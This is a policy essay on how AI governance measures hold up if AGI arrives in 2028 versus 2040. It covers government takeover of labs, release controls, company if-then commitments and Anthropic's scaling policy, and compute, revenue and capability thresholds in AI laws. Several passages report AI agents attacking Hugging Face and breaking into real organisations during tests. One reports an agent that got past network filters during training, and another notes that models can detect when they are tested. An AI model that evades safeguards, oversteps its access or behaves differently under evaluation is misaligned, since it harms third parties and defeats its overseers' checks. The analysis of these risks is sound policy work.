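Secrets are harder to keep for fifteen years than for three. Even the Manhattan Project failed to keep the bomb's design secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave it to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. If an AI project employed 500 researchers and replaced a tenth of them each year, about 650 people would have known its secrets after three years and 1,250 after fifteen. Those who had left would still remember much of what they knew.

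If AGI arrived later, the project would also pass from one president to another. A project started in 2027 would be run by one administration if AGI arrived in 2028, but would go through three presidential elections first if AGI arrived in 2040. Marsh warns that leaders in a government-led race could easily claim that strategy required them to have exclusive access to the best models. Over several terms, more leaders would have the chance to make that claim, and Congress would find it harder to take back powers that the White House had come to regard as normal.

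Aschenbrenner argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance arrangements at AI laboratories collapsed the first time they were tested. This is a strong reason to prefer public control of a superweapon, but it is less reassuring if the project is secret. He notes that Congress and even the vice-president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the leaders of an AI project.

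### Giving the companies back

Aschenbrenner expects companies to return to civilian work once the danger has passed. He points out that Boeing built bombers for the military, then used the technology in its 707 airliner. But Boeing was a private company throughout, so nobody had to privatise it.

Nuclear power, his other main example, took much longer to move out of government control. Congress let companies own reactors from 1954, but the government kept its uranium-enrichment business until 1998, more than fifty years after the Manhattan Project built the first enrichment plants. The privatised company filed for bankruptcy in 2014.

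Short government takeovers are easier to reverse than long ones. The US government took control of the railways at the end of 1917 and returned them in March 1920. The owners still existed and wanted them back, and passengers had gone on using the same trains. If a secret AI project ran for fifteen years, many researchers would have spent most of their careers on classified work. Officials would have to decide which models and methods companies could have. Rivals that had stayed out of the project might object to any company getting them cheaply.

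### Control without ownership

The US government gained considerable control over AI companies in 2026 without buying any of them. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which he began by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Under the order, the National Security Agency would use classified tests to identify models with advanced hacking abilities (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly did not authorise a compulsory licence, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

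Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

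The department was reacting to reports that people could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. An administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reposted.

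The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved (Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*). In July, CNBC's sources said future releases of this kind would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official denied this, saying companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

That August, ARI claimed that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The public evidence up to July supports a weaker claim. In one case the government forced a company to withdraw models it had already released, and in the other it asked a company to restrict a release. Neither is quite "preventing" a release, and two cases in a month hardly prove a regular practice, though the anonymous accounts suggest that one was developing. ARI's claim about the criteria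 is better supported, because the government's tests are classified and outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to fail them.

These cases weaken Aschenbrenner's claim that the government needs its own project. Officials can stop public access to a model within hours, using powers they already have. But restricting releases doesn't stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, where it could speed up AI research, and it doesn't protect the model from spies. Governments have other measures for those problems, and these don't require a takeover either.

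| Measure | If AGI is close | If AGI takes until 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | Companies may not finish the work in time | Companies have time, but staff live with the restrictions for years |
| Government contracts | Quick to sign, and they give officials influence over development | Congress can end or renew them, but companies may come to depend on them |
| Emergency supply priorities | The project gets chips and power first | Other buyers wait behind it for years |
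| Control over releases | Can block public misuse, but not a takeoff inside a company | Foreign customers may switch to models that Washington can't turn off |

Foreign customers are a serious problem for nationalisation if AGI takes a long time to arrive. Mondaq warns that businesses outside the US could suddenly lose AI tools they depend on. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, saw the success of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, as a sign that rules could make America lose the race. As a technology investor, he has an interest in light regulation, but after what happened to Fable, a company in Paris or Tokyo would have good reason to keep a Chinese model in reserve.

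ARI proposes a narrower emergency power. Named senior officials could halt a model's development or use at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic supports a government power to block releases and wants it to follow a transparent legal process (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). Such a process would be more useful the longer AGI takes, because several administrations would use it.

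### Planning a takeover without starting one

Supporters of a government project reasonably reply that preparation takes years and that an improvised takeover would be worse. Aschenbrenner says that officials would need a couple of years to secure the laboratories, learn the subject and make the merged organisation work. The history of the atomic bomb supports him. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and the full project didn't begin until December 1941. Leo Szilard, who drafted the warning, thought official slowness had delayed the project by at least a year.

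Winter and Bullock compare a last-minute AGI project to a student staying up all night before an exam. They are less certain about the future than Aschenbrenner, but they think the readiness they recommend would improve even his project. This readiness should also appeal to people who oppose a government takeover, because a government with other options is less likely to seize the companies in a panic.

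This reply justifies planning but not an early takeover. If AGI arrives in 2040, starting the full project in 2027 would be like starting the Manhattan Project in 1932. Physicists had only just discovered the neutron then, and nobody had yet split a uranium atom, so planners wouldn't have known what kind of factories to build.

Planning is also much cheaper. An office of 50 experts, at $350,000 each, would cost $17.5 million a year, or about $260 million over fifteen years. A project costing $120 billion a year would spend more than that in a day. The office could work out which laboratories to secure first, how to compensate shareholders and who would command the project, and it could draft a law authorising the takeover. When President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. Courts could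 reverse an unplanned takeover of AI companies for the same reason.

Plans also carry some risk. Marsh worries that a law allowing the government to combine the companies' computers could encourage a race with China. A president might also use a ready-made plan too early. Congress could reduce both dangers by waiting to pass the draft law until there was clear evidence that AI was close to automating its own research. It could also set the law to expire after two or three years, so that the companies would return to their owners unless Congress voted to extend it.

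## Company pledges triggered by capabilities

AI companies have already tried tying restrictions to evidence instead of dates. In late 2023 some began publishing *if-then commitments*, promises of the form "if a model has capability X, protection Y must be in place". The company agrees to delay the model if Y isn't ready in time.

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He thought it could appeal to people who expected dangerous AI soon and to those who expected it much later or never. People worried about the next few years could expect the pledges to bring real protections in that time, while sceptics could expect them to require little of companies beyond testing.

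### A model that replaces a weapons expert

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could give the same advice as an expert on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and even fewer of them want to. Anyone with access to such a model would have an expert's help.

The commitment starts with a description of the dangerous capability, which Karnofsky calls a *tripwire*. He imagines a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

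The company may then release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the model's weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. If it can't do both, it shouldn't release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when tests showed a model was close to being able to give the advice.

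Testing for the capability is difficult. Researchers can't run the ideal experiment, in which novices would make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. They could instead set novices a safe task of similar difficulty, or have a human expert play the part of the model in a chat window to learn where advice helps most. Both methods are slow and expensive, so companies mostly use simpler tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. These can identify models that are unlikely to be useful advisers, but a model that does well on them might not be useful either.

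*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as hard as making a weapon. If the model succeeded, the company should assume that the danger might well be real, because no better test would be available.

### What the commitment costs during a long wait

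Suppose that testing costs a company $10 million a year and the protections cost $100 million a year (both figures are invented). Adopting the protections at the start of 2027 would cost the company $1.3 billion by the start of 2040. If it instead tested throughout that period and added the protections only when the capability appeared at the start of 2038, it would spend $130 million on testing and $200 million on protections, or $330 million in total. If the capability had not appeared by 2040, it would spend only the $130 million on testing.

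The company would still need a forecast to decide when to start building strong security, which takes years. Karnofsky suggests that companies predict when their models will reach the tripwire and plan backwards from that date. If the capability arrives sooner than predicted, the company will be unprepared, and if it arrives later, the company will have paid for protections before it needed them.

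Karnofsky wanted tripwires only for dangers that could do tens of billions of dollars of damage and that need difficult protections, since companies should just adopt any protection that is cheap. He left out fraud because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents. His six candidates covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. He also favoured capabilities that might appear fairly soon, so a list written in 2024 would need revising several times if AGI took until 2040.

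A long wait would give researchers time to improve the tests. Karnofsky described the early commitments as experiments and warned that they might not be good enough if extremely dangerous AI came within a few years. But he also expected any given capability to become cheaper to produce, which would bring in more developers and make it less likely that they all followed the same rules.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

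Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

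In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show convincingly that its latest models posed little risk of helping a novice make a weapon, so it switched on its level 3 protections, which include filters on both users' questions and the model's answers. Karnofsky, who had joined the company full-time that January, credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to *jailbreak*, or trick into breaking their rules. The work needed help from many busy teams, and a public commitment made it a priority for all of them.

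Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the promise to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models when it clearly has the lead, or when every competitor with a comparable model has strong protections that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. Otherwise, it publishes safety goals that are "not hard commitments" and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

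### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that the next levels were out of reach. People generally understood them to require security against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would need that security within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build it that quickly without pausing development, potentially for years, or limiting the models' use so severely that the effect would be similar.

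He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it's dangerous. Nine months after switching on the level 3 protections, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) adds that these studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had paused alone on such inconclusive evidence, it would have looked alarmist, and some competitors would have treated the pause as an opportunity.

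The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to fool itself. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have severely damaged the company, so Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he is not a neutral judge.

Some of these problems would be smaller if AI progressed slowly. If Anthropic had been given until 2040, it might have secured its models against foreign spies, probably with government help, and it could have finished its studies before the models they tested were out of date. The old pledge was hardest to keep if AGI was coming soon, which is also when its supporters most wanted it.

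A critic who replied at length to Karnofsky's post called the change a meaningful breach of a promise. Anthropic employees had told the critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic had also repeatedly warned them that they couldn't secure their models against state-backed hackers, and says almost all of them dismissed the warning. The critic also doubts the success at level 3, estimating that about ten hours of work is enough to jailbreak any model, but admits having spent only about five hours thinking about the subject.

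Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the wrong impression. But he points out that the policy always allowed revisions, and that METR's original proposal included an escape clause in case less careful rivals raced ahead. A company using the clause would have had to say openly that it was no longer developing AI safely. Anthropic never had to say this because it changed its policy first. Karnofsky considered waiting and using the clause, but thought that nobody would react and that other companies would learn they could drop promises that became inconvenient. The critic and Karnofsky agree that the higher targets were unrealistic, which makes it harder to excuse Anthropic for letting people rely on them.

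### Thresholds reached in 2026

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. The company paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules and promised an outside evaluation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

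On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical, the first to receive that label. The company released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI gave the strongest cyber tools only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also mistakenly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the staggered release frustrated customers and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised security model for approved defenders.

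This is roughly how an if-then commitment should work. OpenAI found a dangerous capability, strengthened its protections and limited access. But only 27 days passed between its first warning and the release, and OpenAI itself decided when the protections were good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development, which leaves a lot to the company's judgement.

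Anthropic's results on weapons were less clear. Its lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests for this, so the company keeps its level 3 protections on as a precaution, though it doesn't claim to have proved they are needed. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it hadn't crossed CB-2.

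### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their work that summer and autumn, mostly after their models misbehaved. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

| Company | What it stopped | Date | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it planned to release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
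| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold until 28 August | Start date not announced |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Announced by 25 September | Until it was confident in new safeguards |

Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces OpenAI's September pause to an agent that got around network filters during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

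Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe any frontier developer would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of this kind of policy. OpenAI's August pause partly contradicts him. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the evidence about Astra as well as the attack on Hugging Face, so the threshold was part of the reason for the pause. But the pause lasted only two weeks, and none of these pauses shows that a company would stop for years while its competitors carried on.

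Incidents are easier to recognise than capabilities. It doesn't take a randomised trial to establish that an AI agent has attacked a real company. A rule that required a pause after every serious incident would impose little burden in years without such incidents, however late AGI arrived. But it would take effect only after something had gone wrong, so it couldn't replace tests for a danger that might kill millions of people the first time it occurred.

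### Moving the thresholds

A capability trigger doesn't need a date, but someone still has to judge whether a model has the capability. If it does, the company has to follow its rule rather than change it, even if its rivals don't accept the same burden.

Critics complain that companies redefine their thresholds as their models get close to them. The dates in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and in OpenAI's announcements lend some support to this complaint.

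| Change | Date | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | 14 May 2025 | It switched on level 3 that month |
| Anthropic drops its general promise to pause | 24 February 2026 | Two weeks earlier, it had admitted that an AI-research threshold was getting harder to rule out |
| Anthropic revises its threshold for new weapons | 26 May 2026 | Two weeks later, it judged that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed it |
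| Anthropic revises its threshold for automated AI research | 8 July 2026 | That autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed |
| OpenAI is rewriting its whole framework | 18 August 2026 | Astra might have reached Critical |

The timing doesn't prove bad faith, because people often discover that a definition is vague only when they apply it to a real model. Anthropic said that insiders were too few to affect the weapons risk much, and that it changed the weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from that phrase whether the new threshold is easier or harder to cross, but they can compare the wording in the marked-up version Anthropic published. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) presents OpenAI's rewrite as one of several changes to its safety practices, and a rewrite could make the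 rules stricter.

The July change matters most if AGI comes late. In February, Anthropic had set the threshold at a model that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In July, it clarified that a model wouldn't cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasons that progress in that case might continue at the same pace instead of speeding up. But if AGI takes until 2040 because chips and new ideas become harder to come by, AI could take over most AI research without any model ever crossing the threshold.

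Companies could make these changes more credible by applying a new definition only to models whose training starts after they publish it. They could also let outsiders approve changes. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But the board decides on changes to the policy itself, and the trust is only consulted.

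Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, or about once every four months. At that rate, there would be nearly forty more revisions before 2040. Most of them might be harmless, but a single one could remove a promise, as version 3.0 did. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that governments should eventually regulate AI developers more strictly than the companies would regulate themselves. If a law contained the trigger, a company couldn't remove it alone.

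## Dates and thresholds in AI laws

A legislature that doesn't want companies to decide when an AI law's requirements apply has to choose what triggers them. It can choose a date, a *proxy*, or a dangerous capability that somebody tests for. A proxy is something easy to measure that tends to go with danger, such as the computation used to train a model or the developer's revenue. The AI laws in force by the end of 2026 rely mostly on dates and proxies.

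| What sets off the duty | If AI moves faster than expected | If AI moves slower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | Dangerous systems arrive before the duty starts | Companies pay for protections that nobody needs yet |
| Training computation | Efficient models become dangerous below the line | Cheaper chips push ordinary models above it |
| Company revenue | A new company builds a dangerous model before it earns much | Inflation and growth bring in companies far from the frontier |
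| A tested capability | Nobody has a reliable test in time | The duty waits, but someone has to keep testing |

### A deadline that moved

The duties in the EU's AI Act take effect on set dates. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover, for example, AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI that serves as a safety part in regulated products such as lifts. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules.

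| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated output, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The reasons were that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would check compliance. The European Union concluded that, without these, compliance would cost far more than expected. The speed of AI progress played no part. Where legislators did cite changes in the technology, they made the law stricter by adding a ban in the Omnibus on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

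The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the main deadline it postponed. The original date therefore did little to help companies plan, and those that had prepared on time had spent their money more than a year early.

The European Commission first proposed something closer to a trigger. Its November 2025 draft tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, according to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which are easier to plan around. But if the standards are late again, the EU will have to either enforce rules that companies don't know how to follow or move the dates a second time.

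Postponing a deadline can also have effects that outlast the delay. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The postponement therefore gives companies 16 more months to bring exempt hiring or credit systems to market. Those designs could stay on sale for years if AI improves slowly, but if it improves quickly, companies will soon redesign them and lose the exemption.

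The start date of a law on biased hiring software matters little to the question of AGI, because the software does harm whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2040. A fixed date would be much riskier for a rule aimed at AGI itself. A licensing rule that took effect in January 2030 would be up to two years late for AGI in 2028 and ten years early for AGI in 2040.

Dates work better when they are based on how long people need to prepare. An earlier version of SB 53 required audits starting in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Legislators later dropped the audits. They can reasonably guess how long an industry needs without forecasting AI progress, although they can still get it wrong, as the EU did.

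### The $100 million line in SB 1047

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as archived in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, combined two proxies. The bill covered a new model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. For further training of an existing covered model, the thresholds were 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million.

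The cost test would have kept small companies out as chips got cheaper, but it would also have missed anyone who copied a dangerous ability cheaply. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, while computing prices fall by 30%. The cost of the ability is then multiplied each year by:

1/3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.23

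An ability that cost $1 billion when it first appeared would cost less than $100 million about 19 months later. A developer could then train an equally capable model that the bill would not cover.

A state agency would have reset the computation threshold every year from 2027, but this couldn't have solved the problem. A model had to exceed both thresholds to be covered, and the agency couldn't change the $100 million cost threshold, which was adjusted only for inflation. Even if the agency had lowered the computation threshold to 10²⁴ operations, a model that cost $20 million would not have been covered.

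Governor Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

Newsom's criticism of SB 1047's threshold was sound, but he didn't propose a better one. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ operations without any cost test. The two decisions are easier to reconcile given what each bill required of developers above the threshold. SB 1047 would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish and report information, so a badly placed threshold does much less damage.

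### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

Three months after the veto, DeepSeek released V3, its near-frontier model. DeepSeek reported that training took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which it priced at $2 an hour, for a total of about $5.6 million. That is one-eighteenth of SB 1047's cost threshold. The training used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of California's computing threshold.

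The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips, so nobody could have built V3 from scratch for that amount.

These omissions make the figure a misleading guide to the cost of building an AI company, but they hardly matter for SB 1047. The bill counted only the computing used to train the model, at market prices, and not the research that led up to it. Even if a fair price for the chips had been five times what DeepSeek assumed, V3 would have cost about $28 million, well below the bill's cost threshold.

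V3 also came after other companies had shown that models of its quality were possible. The first model to reach a new level usually costs far more, so cost is a reasonable proxy for who will get there first. If AGI arrives in 2028, regulators will care most about a handful of leaders, all far above the threshold. If it arrives in 2040, they will have had many more years of low-cost followers to worry about.

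### The EU's 10²⁵ presumption

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer has to notify the Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

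A single compute threshold can fail to cover efficient models while covering harmless ones. At V3's prices, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would have cost a little under $20 million in 2024. If computing prices fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost less than $5 million in 2028 and about $60,000 in 2040. A university department could then cross the threshold that Europe set for the most powerful models in the world. V3 itself used only about a third of 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption didn't cover it even in 2024.

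Developers can argue that harmless models above the threshold should be exempt, and officials can designate efficient models that fall below it. Both processes take officials' time, and would take more each year that the threshold stayed the same.

### Why New York switched to revenue

New York's RAISE Act originally defined a "large developer" as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to JD Supra. The law also covered distilled models if their computing cost more than $5 million, a rule that directly addressed companies following frontier developers at lower cost.

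The March 2026 amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced the spending test with California's test of $500 million in revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also has no separate rule for distilled models, so a distilled model now seems to count only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

Revenue is easy to check, but the law uses the previous calendar year's figure, and that delay is long if AI is advancing quickly. Suppose a company trains a very capable model with investors' money and starts selling it in April 2028. It can't count as a large developer until January 2029. Until then it needn't publish a safety framework or tell officials about the risks of using the model internally. This case is realistic, since Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever,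 had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling anything.

A spending test would have covered such a company sooner, but outsiders can't easily see what a private company spends on training. Legislators could use both tests and cover any developer that meets either one.

### Has any law used a capability trigger?

The American state laws largely do not depend on what a model can do. In California and New York, the duties apply based on computation and revenue, though large developers must also set their own capability thresholds. SB 1047, which never became law, came closer to a capability test. Before releasing a model that had passed the cost test, a developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage.

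The EU AI Act uses a capability trigger. It classifies a model as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, as measured by suitable technical tools and benchmarks. High training compute only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. The trigger is unusual because it depends on how close a model is to the frontier, not on how dangerous it is. The leading models would therefore still qualify even if progress stopped for ten years.

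President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which was not a statute, defined one class of models partly by their performance at dangerous tasks. In practice, its reporting rules applied above 10²⁶ operations until officials worked out something better, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems for government testing, also starting from 10²⁶ operations. The broader claim that no bill before Congress up to December 2026 contained a true capability trigger is unproven, and OpenAI's call that September for national rules based on capabilities makes it more likely that such a bill existed.

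### Why legislators prefer proxies

California's SB 53 shows what legislators want from a threshold. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A computation threshold does well on the first two criteria and passably on the third, while a capability test does badly on all three.

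SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down. A test can't trigger duties like these because there is no model to test yet, so legislators would have to rely on a prediction of what the model will be able to do.

A developer that tests its own model knows it best but has the most to lose from a bad result. A government agency is more independent, but the US agency had funding for fewer than 30 technical staff in 2026. Either way, the model might behave differently during the test. Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested, though nobody designed them to.

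If the legislature leaves the details to an agency, companies can challenge the agency in court. American courts require Congress to give agencies an understandable principle to follow. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation for decisions of great economic and political importance, and stopping the release of a model worth billions of dollars would probably be one. Since 2024, judges have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If a law applied to models with "dangerous capabilities" and left officials to decide what that meant, companies would therefore be likely to sue, and a court might suspend the rule while experts for each side argued about the test.

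These are good reasons to describe the capability in the statute, but capability triggers are still possible. Governments already use trials that manufacturers pay for to decide whether a drug is safe enough to sell, and courts review those decisions.

### Keeping a threshold up to date

Laws can let officials update thresholds that become outdated. The Commission can adjust the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by a *delegated act*, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block but don't have to approve. EU law allows this only for "non-essential elements" of a regulation. It is debatable whether a threshold that decides which models a law covers is non-essential.

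SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the threshold, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members, with the Senate's consent, and the legislature's leaders would have appointed the other four. Voters would have had very indirect control over the threshold. A hostile governor could have dismissed the five and replaced them with people who preferred a higher threshold, without asking the legislature to repeal anything.

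Review clauses leave the decision to elected politicians, who can ignore the review. New York's office, for example, can recommend a change to the 10²⁶ figure but has no express power to make it. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation "may be needed at that time", but nothing obliges a later legislature to check whether that time has come. More encouragingly, the AI Act's list of banned practices was under regular review, and the EU added a ban on sexual images less than two years after the Act entered into force.

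An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to keep a law, but it may also let a small group that could never repeal the law stop its renewal. Suppose a law passed in 2027 has to be renewed every five years, and each renewal has an 80% chance of success. The law would still be in force if AGI arrived in 2028, but it would have to survive two renewals to last until 2040, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

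Letting the officials' power expire might be better than letting the protection expire. If legislators didn't renew that power, the last threshold would stay in place. As computing got cheaper, the law would cover more small companies, which would have a strong reason to demand a vote.

### A model clause

A clause that combined these tools might read:

1. A developer must let the national testing agency examine a model before releasing it, or using it widely inside the company, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations or the developer spent over $100 million on AI research in the past year. The agency may call in any other model that seems equally capable.
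2. If the model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, break into well-protected computer systems unaided, or do most of its developer's research, the developer must restrict it until the protections listed in this law are in place.
3. If the tests are inconclusive after 60 days, rule 2 applies for six months. Only a court may extend this.
4. The agency may change the figures in rule 1 once a year, unless the legislature objects. Only the legislature may change the list in rule 2.
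5. The agency's power to change the figures lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. Everything else stays in force.

Suppose this takes effect in July 2027 and AGI arrives at the end of 2028. The figures in rule 1 hardly matter, because every leading developer exceeds them. Rule 3 matters most, because the agency has had less than 18 months to develop its tests and many results will be unclear. Six months of restrictions could be valuable then. The clause would be weakest for models used inside the companies. A model might gradually take over research during weeks of ordinary use, and the company could argue that it had never started "using it widely". An agency the size of the one in 2026 would also struggle to examine several models a year from each developer.

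If AGI arrives in 2040 instead, rule 1 needs the yearly changes. At V3's prices and a 30% annual fall, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $600,000 by then, so an unchanged threshold would send many harmless models to the agency. The restrictions on automated research would have burdened no one until AI could do it. The rule on hacking would have applied from the start, because OpenAI's Astra already had roughly the ability it covers in 2026. By the 2030s, defenders might have used similar models to repair most of the weaknesses that made that ability dangerous. The restriction's burdens would then outweigh its benefits, but removing it would require a vote in the legislature.

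## A slowdown that starts when coding is automated

The model clause would restrict any AI model that can do most of its developer's research. Many people in the industry want a broader slowdown at about the same point, by all the frontier developers together. The most detailed American plan for such a slowdown is tied to the Automated Coder milestone instead of a date, so somebody has to be able to tell when AI has reached it.

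### A letter, an essay and a plan

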